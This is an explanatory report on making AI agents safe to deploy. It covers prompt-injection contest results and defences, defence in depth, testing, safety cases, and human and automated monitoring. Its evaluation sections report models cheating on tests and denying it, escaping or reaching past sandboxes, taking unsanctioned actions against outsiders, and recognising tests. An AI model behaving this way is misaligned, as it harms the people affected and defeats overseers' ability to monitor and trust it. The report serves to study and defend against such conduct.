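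The best recent evidence on how well models resist attacks comes from public contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a contest in which attackers succeeded against most of the 22 models on nearly every type of forbidden behaviour within ten tries. Dziemian and colleagues ran a more demanding contest, in which an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final response. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

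These figures don't predict how often attacks will succeed in an office. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which few real attackers do. But each attack was limited to one turn, whereas a real attacker might build up to a request over several messages. Models have also improved. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest.

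An agent's setting can affect its security as much as the model does. According to Anthropic's February 2026 figures, reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempted attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the latter only to 57.1%. The success rate for a single attempt therefore understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. The employer could limit the number of attempts by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message, though an attacker can change address.

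Some defences work by changing what the model reads or how it responds. *INFUSE* (2026) describes 41,824 attacks on 19 models across 40 long tasks. Strengthening the model's instructions was the most effective single defence, but its effect on ordinary usefulness varied by model. Filters designed to catch harmful chat worked poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, and models rarely refused an attack openly.

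*Parallax* (2026) gives a plausible reason such defences fall short. A warning in the model's instructions relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. Training has a similar weakness, because a model can refuse a malicious request only if it recognises it as malicious. Casper and Mindermann also cite evidence that models acting as agents often comply with harmful requests they would refuse as chatbots.

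Checks outside the model have done better in tests than defences that rely on the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract protected information over campaigns of 500 rounds, adapting its approach as it learned. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, and the strongest lasted between 247 and 277 rounds. A filter on the model's output let no protected information through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were a random sample, the true leak rate would probably be below one in 5,000, but a different attacker might do better. The test also covered only direct attacks by users, not instructions hidden in an email, and checking an answer for protected information is probably easier than telling whether a payment is legitimate.

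Progent, an open-source tool, comes closer to the accounts office because it checks an agent's tool calls against rules that the model can't override. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers designed attacks specifically against it and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, while the agent remained useful. The attacks targeted an obvious weak point, the component that uses a language model to update the rules. A low success rate can mislead in such tests, because an agent that can't carry out the attacker's task will look secure.

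No defence here justifies giving the assistant free access to a bank account. The external limits matter because some attacks will get through.

### Five levels of nuclear defence

Nuclear engineers also assume that any single protection may fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arranges a plant's defences in five levels, which it first described in 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident, according to Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*. Nuclear Engineering International summarises the levels, which have rough equivalents in the accounts office:

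| Level | Aim in a nuclear plant | Rough equivalent for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent departures from normal operation | Narrow permissions and a well-tested agent |
| 2 | Detect and control departures | Check each payment request against the order |
| 3 | Prevent damage to the reactor core | Have the bank enforce a daily cap |
| 4 | Limit the consequences of an accident | Cancel credentials, recall payments, restore the ledger |
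| 5 | Limit harm from released radioactivity | Warn people whose data leaked and help them |

People designing agents tend to concentrate on the upper rows. The lower ones are cheap by comparison, and they help whatever caused the failure.

The number of levels of defence matters less than whether one event can defeat several of them. The IAEA's *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* requires the levels to be as independent as practicable. It also tells designers to consider diversity, meaning equipment that works in different ways, and physical separation, so that a fire or flood can't reach all the equipment. SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) lists the independence of the levels as a lesson of Fukushima Daiichi. In March 2011 a tsunami there flooded the backup generators or the switchgear that connected them to the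 reactors. Only one emergency generator kept supplying power. It was air-cooled and above the flood, while most of the others needed seawater for cooling.

Diversity in an AI system could mean pairing a model with a fixed rule or a human check. Separation could mean putting the payment cap at the bank, protected by a password that the assistant's administrators don't have. Some cloud services also separate agents from one another. For example, Tencent Cloud offers a sandbox in which each agent has its own operating system kernel, so that a crash or break-in doesn't spread to other agents on the same machine.

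The IAEA has a method for finding gaps in a plant's defences, which it updated in *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024). Assessors list what could stop each safety function from working and how that could happen. The 2026 survey of agent security attempted something similar by placing defences in a grid of seven layers of an agent's system and four timescales of attack. Seven of the 28 squares were empty. Defences were concentrated where researchers had already studied the attacks, so a company could buy many products and still have no defence in those seven squares.

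### When several layers fail together

Suppose the office has three layers of protection against forged invoices, and each misses 10% of them. If the layers fail independently, one forged invoice in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a style of forgery that fools all three. That cause makes all three layers fail together 1% of the time. The other failures, 9% for each layer, remain independent and coincide about 0.07% of the time (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09). In total, all of the office's layers fail together about 1.07% of the time, or once in 93 times. That is nearly eleven times as often as if all the failures were independent. Testing each layer alone would not reveal the difference, because each still fails 10% of the time.

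Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness barely helps. All four would fail together about once in 99 times, compared with once in 10,000 if they were independent. If the office instead kept three layers and cut the share of failures they have in common from a tenth to a hundredth, all three would fail together about once in 500 times.

A checker that runs on a copy of the assistant's model probably has the same blind spots, because it had the same training. If it also reads the original email, one hidden instruction can reach both the assistant and the checker. Suppose each misses 10% of forgeries and half of those failures are shared. Together they would miss about one forgery in 19, compared with one in 100 if their failures were independent. The checker would still catch some forgeries that the assistant misses, but far fewer than the employer might expect.

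A checker from another developer should do better, but Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may exaggerate how much the models' weaknesses overlap. The contest also produced 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model that worked on none of the closed models, so models don't share every weakness.

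The employer can make the checker more independent by giving it different information. A short program could compare the account number in each payment request with a register of approved suppliers, without using the email. No wording in an invoice can make the program approve an account that isn't in the register, so it will mostly fail for other reasons, such as a mistake in the register. The check is no longer independent if the assistant can edit the register, because a single hidden instruction could change the account number in both the request and the register.

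## Testing an agent and arguing that it is safe enough

After capping the office assistant's payments and narrowing its access, the employer still has to decide whether to switch it on. Tests help, but they are limited because rare failures take an impractical number of trials to find and the latest models often detect that they are being tested. Aircraft manufacturers and banks can't test everything either, so they also examine how a system works and who built it, and they pay people to look for its faults.

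### What developers test before release

The most familiar tests measure task reliability. The tester gives the agent a set of tasks, and a grader decides whether it succeeded. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's advice to use a fixed program as the grader where possible, a language model where necessary, and a person where a result needs further checking. A program can confirm that the office assistant sent £1,240 to the right account, but a model or a person has to judge whether a query to a supplier was clear. One run per task isn't enough. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and the second figure matters more to an office that gets the same kind of invoice every day.

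Other tests measure how much harm a model could do or help someone do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems, in work that includes cyber, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Testers want to see a model's full ability, so they may use a version that seldom refuses. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes how testers asked a variant with reduced safety training to plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

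An agent may be able to do something harmful and still not do it, so testers also give it chances to cheat, exceed its access or hide a mistake, and see what it does. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tried this with five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Casper and Mindermann describe Petri, an Anthropic tool that automates much of this testing because people can't try enough situations by hand. One agent builds a realistic setting and plays it out over many turns with the model under test. Other models then score the transcripts and pass the most worrying ones to people.

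When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its usual extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security work at the highest rate of the models compared, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. A single safety score would hide this difference, and whether the result is an improvement depends on who will use the model.

Testing agents in groups, as Vaid did with cheating, is the least developed kind of testing. Casper and Mindermann cite Microsoft's tests of agent networks, which found malicious messages that spread themselves from agent to agent and false information that grows as agents repeat it. Commercial secrecy can make it hard to test agents that belong to different companies together.

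### Deciding what the tests must show

Under the Singapore principle of validated deployment, the criteria for releasing an agent should depend on how independently it acts, how sensitive its work is and what it can do. An assistant that sorts invoices into folders needs less evidence before release than one that pays them. The agent's developer builds the test environments and grading methods. The deployer sets the criteria for its own office and decides how much autonomy to allow. Third parties check the results under realistic conditions.

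Casper and Mindermann treat approval as provisional. They cite an Amazon Web Services scheme in which a system starts with mandatory human oversight and automatically loses some autonomy when a security problem occurs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for AI risk calls for an explicit decision on whether to go ahead. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices than other stages of an agent's life.

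Multi-agent stability is a group's resilience against failures caused by interactions between its agents. Developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information, and deployers should test the whole group even if every agent has passed alone. They can't test every combination, because even ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 possible groups of two or more for a single task. This makes fixed limits attractive, since they reduce how far a failure can spread, although they don't make a group behave well. For example, Anthropic's service for running agents limits how many times agents can delegate a task onward and how many can work at once, and it keeps subagents' working information separate.

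### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between an agent's test results and its performance in use the evaluation gap, and it has three parts.

Some benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to measure. A model may have seen the answers in training, or it may find a loophole in the test, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. If a test of the office assistant checks only that the ledger balances at the end of the day, an assistant that invents an entry to make it balance will pass.

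Even an accurate test score may not predict performance in real use, because the mix of easy and hard cases can differ. Suppose the assistant handles 99% of tidy invoices correctly but only 80% of awkward ones, such as blurred scans and part-deliveries. If 5% of the test invoices are awkward, its error rate on the test is about 2%. If 20% of the office's real invoices are awkward, its error rate there is 4.8%, even though its accuracy on each type is the same. An employer can correct for this if it knows the mix, which is a good reason to test on its own past invoices.

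The third part is harder to correct, because some failures are of kinds that no test designer imagined. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed gives a rough estimate of how likely new kinds are to appear. If 3,000 trial tasks produce twelve kinds of failure that each happened only once, the chance that the next task will produce an entirely new outcome is about 12 in 3,000, or one in 250. Many one-off failures suggest that many other kinds remain unseen. But the estimate holds only while the work resembles the trial, and it can't account for an attacker who hasn't yet appeared.

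### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, widens all three parts of the gap. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The news report also describes Google's Gemini 4 Argon writing in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

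The model may have considered the possibility of a test and carried on as it would have anyway, so the 96% isn't the share of runs in which it behaved differently. Anthropic has a narrower measure, in which an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states and an AI judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met that standard, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema fairly criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on the model's behaviour. The direction determines whether the test results are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

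Testers can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing the internal signs of that awareness and running the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour rose somewhat in some tests. The method may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so the second result doesn't necessarily show how the model would behave in real use.

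A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better than usual, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Mythos 5 through a replay of a test in which an earlier model had attacked real outsiders. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators can't rely on good behaviour in the same way, although it is what a developer usually wants to demonstrate.

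Car regulators have dealt with a cruder version of this problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected the laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. European regulators responded by adding tests on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for the office assistant is a trial on live invoices, with a person approving each payment. The model would then have far fewer signs that it was being tested.

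### From a scenario to an hour of use

The percentages from Anthropic's sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2 are easy to misread. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model was less likely to escape in controlled tests. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

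That is a nearly thirteenfold improvement. But 3.1% is the chance that an agent misbehaves in a situation testers designed to invite misbehaviour. To get a rate per hour, we would have to multiply it by how often such situations arise, which nobody knows. If an agent meets one every 100 hours, it would misbehave about once every four and a half months of continuous running, but if it meets one every 10,000 hours, it would do so about once every 37 years.

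The average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. A model might misbehave 3.1% of the time in every scenario, or every time in about three scenarios out of a hundred and never in the rest. In the second case, an employer whose work resembles one of those scenarios would see the model misbehave constantly. Part of the fall from 39% could also come from better recognition of tests, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 identifies situations as possible tests more often than its other recent models do.

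Small samples also add uncertainty. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the AISI test that Järviniemi and colleagues replayed. That is 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, even for exactly the same task.

### How many trials it takes

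An agent that makes an error in 1 of every 100 steps will finish 37% of its 100-step tasks without an error. To finish 99% of them without an error, it needs an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 steps.

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that chance drops to 5% after about 30,000 trials. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the target rate. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000. At 20,000 payments a year, the accounts office would need eighteen months to reach even 30,000.

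For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, the same approximation gives three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody could establish the reliability of life-critical flight software this way. Agents have the advantage that a developer can run many copies at once, so 100,000 copies could complete those hours in less than three and a half years. But copies that work through the same test cases repeat one another's results, and it is difficult to write enough realistic situations to fill 340,000 years.

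Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a related result in the same year. If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about even. An assistant that has made 1,000 flawless payments would have roughly a 50% chance of making the next 1,000 flawlessly. To be more confident, the employer needs other evidence that the assistant is reliable, such as knowledge of how it works.

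### How aviation gets round the limit

For software, aviation's other reason is development assurance, the graded checking of how engineers wrote it. The main standard, DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts, sets these requirements:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, with proof that each one matters |
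| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |

The objectives include checking that each requirement is clear, that the code meets it, and that all the code serves a requirement. At Level A, someone other than the developer has to check 30 of the 71 objectives.

Suppose a program pays an invoice if it matches an order and either the supplier is on the register or the manager has approved the invoice. These three conditions have eight possible combinations. Testing at Level A, the top level, needs four well-chosen cases, which together show that changing any one condition by itself can change the result. A program that ignored the register would fail these tests.

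None of this produces a failure rate, and DO-178C warns against inferring one from a software level. Confidence comes from experience with software developed this way and from three other practices.

Redundancy lowers the reliability that testers must demonstrate for each part. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Showing that one channel fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 test units can run in four months. With software, independence is hard to achieve. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. Over a million tests, different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance.

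Manufacturers also analyse aircraft part by part, using fault trees to combine measurable failure rates. The employer can analyse the bank's daily cap and the supplier register in the same way, but not the language model, which is the only part without a dependable failure rate.

Approval also comes in stages. Twin-engined airliners once had to stay within an hour of an airport, in case an engine failed. In 1985 US regulators began to allow up to two hours. In 1988 they allowed three, for airlines with a year's experience at two hours and aircraft whose engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours. The employer could closely follow this example. The assistant might first draft payments for a person to approve, then pay up to £500 unaided, then up to £5,000. If a person checks 3,000 drafts in a row, which takes about eight weeks, and finds no mistakes, the error rate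 is probably below 1 in 1,000. This approach works well for an agent that handles the same types of invoice at each stage. It is less suited to a research agent, whose tasks at the third stage may have little in common with those at the first.

Process assurance transfers less well to AI agents. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, would suit the scaffolding around a model, which is ordinary software. The model itself runs on a fairly short program, and almost any test exercises nearly all of that code. But the model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and engineers can't trace a requirement to any particular one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has developed guidance for machine learning that puts more weight on the training data and the learning process. The 2024 version covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems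 for later.

A safety argument also depends on rating the severity of failures correctly. Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as only a "major" failure in normal flight, because it assumed pilots would respond correctly within seconds. That rating helped justify letting the software rely on a single sensor. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and the pilots did not regain control.

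### Model validation in banks

Banks use thousands of mathematical models to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses, and a bad one can cost billions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing that risk. Under the guidance, validators check whether a model's design suits its purpose, monitor whether it still works as conditions change, and compare its predictions with what happened.

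The guidance's central idea is "effective challenge", which means criticism from people who are objective and informed enough to find a model's weaknesses, and able to get them fixed. These critics need incentives that don't depend on the model's approval, the competence to understand it, and enough influence that managers act on what they find. If a company asks the office assistant's own project team to test it, the testers' incentives depend on its approval. Hiring a junior auditor who can't delay the launch doesn't meet the standard either, because the auditor has too little influence.

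Review by a bank's own validators can fail, as it did at JPMorgan Chase. In early 2012 the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the measured risk of a large portfolio of trades in London. The portfolio lost about $6 billion. Staff ran the model through spreadsheets, copying data by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The validators had approved the model despite known shortcomings, while the trading unit pressed them to hurry.

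Banks also have a formal way to detect a faulty model. Under the Basel market-risk rules, a bank predicts the daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days, then counts the days on which it loses more. Over 250 trading days, there should be two or three. If the model is right, the chance of ten or more is about 0.03%, so at that point supervisors presume that the model is faulty and the bank must hold more capital. The employer could adopt the same rule. If the rate predicted from tests is four stray payments a year and the office finds ten in a year, the assistant should go back to drafting payments for approval, because the chance of finding that many would be under 1% if the prediction were sound.

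The 2011 guidance also applied to models that banks bought from suppliers, even when the supplier kept the workings secret. In that case the bank had to rely more on its own tests and on tracking the model's results. A company that buys an agent is usually in the same position. In April 2026 US regulators replaced the guidance with a revised version that does not cover generative AI or agents. A bank can still apply effective challenge to an agent, but no supervisory text explains how.

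### Safety cases

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry used safety cases early on, and they spread after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry concluded that following detailed rules had not been enough. Since 1992, operators of British offshore installations have had to make a case, which the regulator examines, that they have identified and controlled the major hazards.

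The argument starts with a claim about a particular use, then divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. For the office assistant, the top claim might be that it is safe enough to pay registered suppliers up to £5,000 in this office until its model or tools change. The employer would define "safe enough" as an expected loss of at most £60,000 a year from ordinary errors, and no more than £100,000 on any day. The case could then be quite short:

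| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors cost at most £60,000 a year | 3,000 supervised payments without an error, 20,000 payments a year, an average loss of £3,000 | The trial missed the year-end rush |
| A hijacked assistant can't pay out more than £100,000 a day | The bank rejected test payments above the cap | The attacker also has the finance manager's password |
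| The assistant behaves in use as it did in the trial | The trial used live invoices | The developer updates the model |
| Someone will notice if errors increase | A clerk compares payments with orders every day | The clerk is away and nobody takes over |

The first row uses the trial's upper limit of one error in 1,000 payments, which gives 20 errors a year. The last column is the most useful because it shows when the approval runs out.

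Safety cases for advanced AI are mostly sketches and templates so far. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four kinds of argument: that a system can't cause the harm, that outside controls would stop it, that it wouldn't cause the harm even though it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. AISI researchers published a template for the first kind that year, using test results to argue that a model lacks the skill for serious cyberattacks. Developers lose this argument as models improve. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released. Developers of models like these have to argue from controls or from trustworthiness, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, makes trustworthiness much harder to support.

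Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is structured much like a safety case and covers real models. Its argument about misaligned behaviour has eight numbered claims. One of them, that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, rests on four smaller claims about earlier models, experiments with deliberately adverse training, the training these models received, and Anthropic's own assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would most weaken the claim about its own assessment.

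If a conclusion depends on eight independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true, the conclusion is only 66% likely to be true. Anthropic's argument is stronger than this because some of its claims are fallbacks. One fallback is that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if a model had severe misalignment that nobody had found. But terms such as "somewhat likely" make it hard for an outsider to judge how strong the whole argument is. Anthropic revised its conclusion from a very low risk to a low one after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

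Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She wants engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe instead. The Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, is an example. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for more than thirty years. They left many hazards unresolved and missed the one that probably caused the fire.

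Defenders of safety cases reply that critics can at least challenge a written argument, whereas a folder of good test results can hide the same bias. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want authors to search for "defeaters" (reasons a claim might be false) and record how they resolved each one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to change what their authors look for.

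The reply is persuasive only if the critics are as independent and influential as bank validators are supposed to be. Otherwise the people arguing that the agent is safe will tend to list the defeaters they can answer. The employer could have someone outside the project write the last column of the table, and let that person postpone the launch.

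## Supervising and stopping agents in operation

Once the office assistant is paying real invoices, a person or an automated check has to notice when it goes wrong and stop it before the loss grows. People do this badly when they have to approve hundreds of routine actions a day. Automated checks have done better in recent tests, but they also miss some problems. In reactors, stock exchanges and aircraft, engineers and regulators set up fairly simple automatic mechanisms in advance to handle the fastest decisions.

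### Four principles for an agent in use

Runtime assurance means making sure that an agent in operation still has the properties that testers checked before release. The office assistant can drift without any update, because it keeps notes on suppliers and one false note may affect every later payment. Casper and Mindermann want its developer to check new information before the assistant stores it, and to save copies of its memory so that the office can restore an earlier one. The deployer keeps sessions separate and decides when to intervene. Any monitor for drift must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's reports. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, for example, runs auxiliary agents alongside the main one. Casper and Mindermann see runtime assurance as an engineering principle that is still being developed.

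Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's work at any point, without the agent interfering. The stop mechanism therefore has to sit outside the model, in software with higher privileges. It should also offer milder options than a full shutdown. IBM's framework can slow the agent's tool calls, cut it off from sensitive resources or, in critical cases, use a permanent kill switch. Casper and Mindermann find wide agreement that people should be able to interrupt agents. The EU's AI Act requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems, and a Chinese framework calls for "one-click control". How to build these controls is less settled, especially how to reverse what an agent has already done.

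A log might show that the assistant paid £1,240 to a new account. A legible record would also show that it had treated an email as notice that the supplier had changed banks. To make records legible, the developer builds a display that combines the agent's plan, tool use and compliance with the rules, and the deployer chooses which decisions to flag as they happen. Casper and Mindermann call legibility one of the best-established requirements in AI governance, but conventional methods of explaining AI decisions work poorly for agents. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match how it reached its answer, and it may be becoming a worse source of information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI's own evaluations found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

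Human oversight requires people to make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Singapore's government framework suggests asking for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when the agent behaves unusually, and at any limits the user has set. The developer builds the pause and the approval screen, and the deployer chooses when to use them. An agent that performs well can be given fewer checks. Casper and Mindermann describe this principle as still developing, and say that approval of every action "is already showing strain".

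### What a person should approve

Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 actions a day, 80 of them payments. A reviewer who spends ten seconds approving each action needs 2.8 hours a day, but ten seconds is hardly enough to open an invoice and compare it with an order. At a minute each, the reviews take nearly 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time jobs, and the assistant has to keep stopping for approval.

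The employer could require approval only for risky actions. If these are the 80 payments and 20 changes to suppliers' details, checking them at a minute each would take an hour and 40 minutes. Deciding what counts as risky is difficult, and a risky action classed as safe gets no check. A fixed rule such as "any payment to a new account" is more dependable than asking the model to rate its own actions. Other agents may need fewer approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of actions by agents on the company's public platform appeared irreversible, though a Claude model made that judgement.

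Reviewing a sample afterwards takes the least time, and it suits mistakes the office can reverse. If one ledger entry in 100 is wrong, a clerk who checks 50 random entries a day has about a 40% chance of finding an error on the first day and a 92% chance within a working week. That is soon enough to correct a ledger but probably too late to recover a payment to a fraudster.

The employer can combine all three. It could require approval for payments to new accounts, have software check the other payments, and review a sample of the ledger entries.

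### How well people review

Many people who use coding agents choose not to approve each action. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show how often users prevent harm. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections, and sometimes because Claude was slow or doing too much.

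Users who get permission requests approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so this figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

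Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had none of their own work at risk, so the gap between the check and the human reviewers may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, adding the human reviewers to the automated check would have raised the rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just six of the 116 commands it missed.

Users rejected whole plans much more often, 39% of the time. Some of those rejections were probably about the approach rather than safety, but people may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. The office could have a clerk approve one list of payments each morning instead of responding to 80 separate requests.

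Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system more than it deserves. To study it, Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check ten suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025, cited by Bengio and colleagues). The workers believed that the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them and planted errors in some. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they could spot only if they understood the reporting rules. If the same held in an accounts office, staff would catch a mistyped total more easily than a correctly formatted invoice for work that nobody ordered.

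Some workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more of the wrong suggestions, apparently to save effort, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no clear difference. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more careful with the rest. People with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, which is a reason not to choose reviewers who are especially enthusiastic about the assistant.

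Other research finds weaker automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a rate of 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that medical experts assessing tissue images abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 cases (about 7%). A review of earlier studies, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found much weaker evidence of the bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs.

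An experienced accountant would therefore probably do better than Anthropic's testers. But the cadets and medical experts formed their own view before they considered the AI's advice, whereas an approval request shows the reviewer a finished answer. The office could likewise show a clerk the invoice and ask for the amount and account number before revealing what the assistant had entered. This takes longer, so it makes most sense for payments to new accounts.

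### What automated monitors add

An automated monitor can check every action in a fraction of the time a person needs, and it doesn't become less thorough after 50 requests. It can also look for patterns across a whole session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a long-running model that had failed in ways its tests hadn't revealed. The company paused internal access and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. For the office assistant, such a monitor might detect ten payments of £4,900 to the same new supplier, each within the £5,000 limit.

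A monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose one of the assistant's 1,000 daily actions is harmful, and the monitor catches 89% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It will raise about ten false alarms a day, few enough for a clerk to investigate properly. If it flags 10% of harmless actions, it will raise about 100 a day, and the clerk may start dismissing alarms out of habit.

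An office can act earlier and on weaker evidence if it has a milder, cheaper option than shutting an agent down. If a needless pause costs £20 in delays and a stray payment costs £3,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a stray payment is above about one in 150. If the only response is a shutdown that costs £1,500, the chance has to be above one in two.

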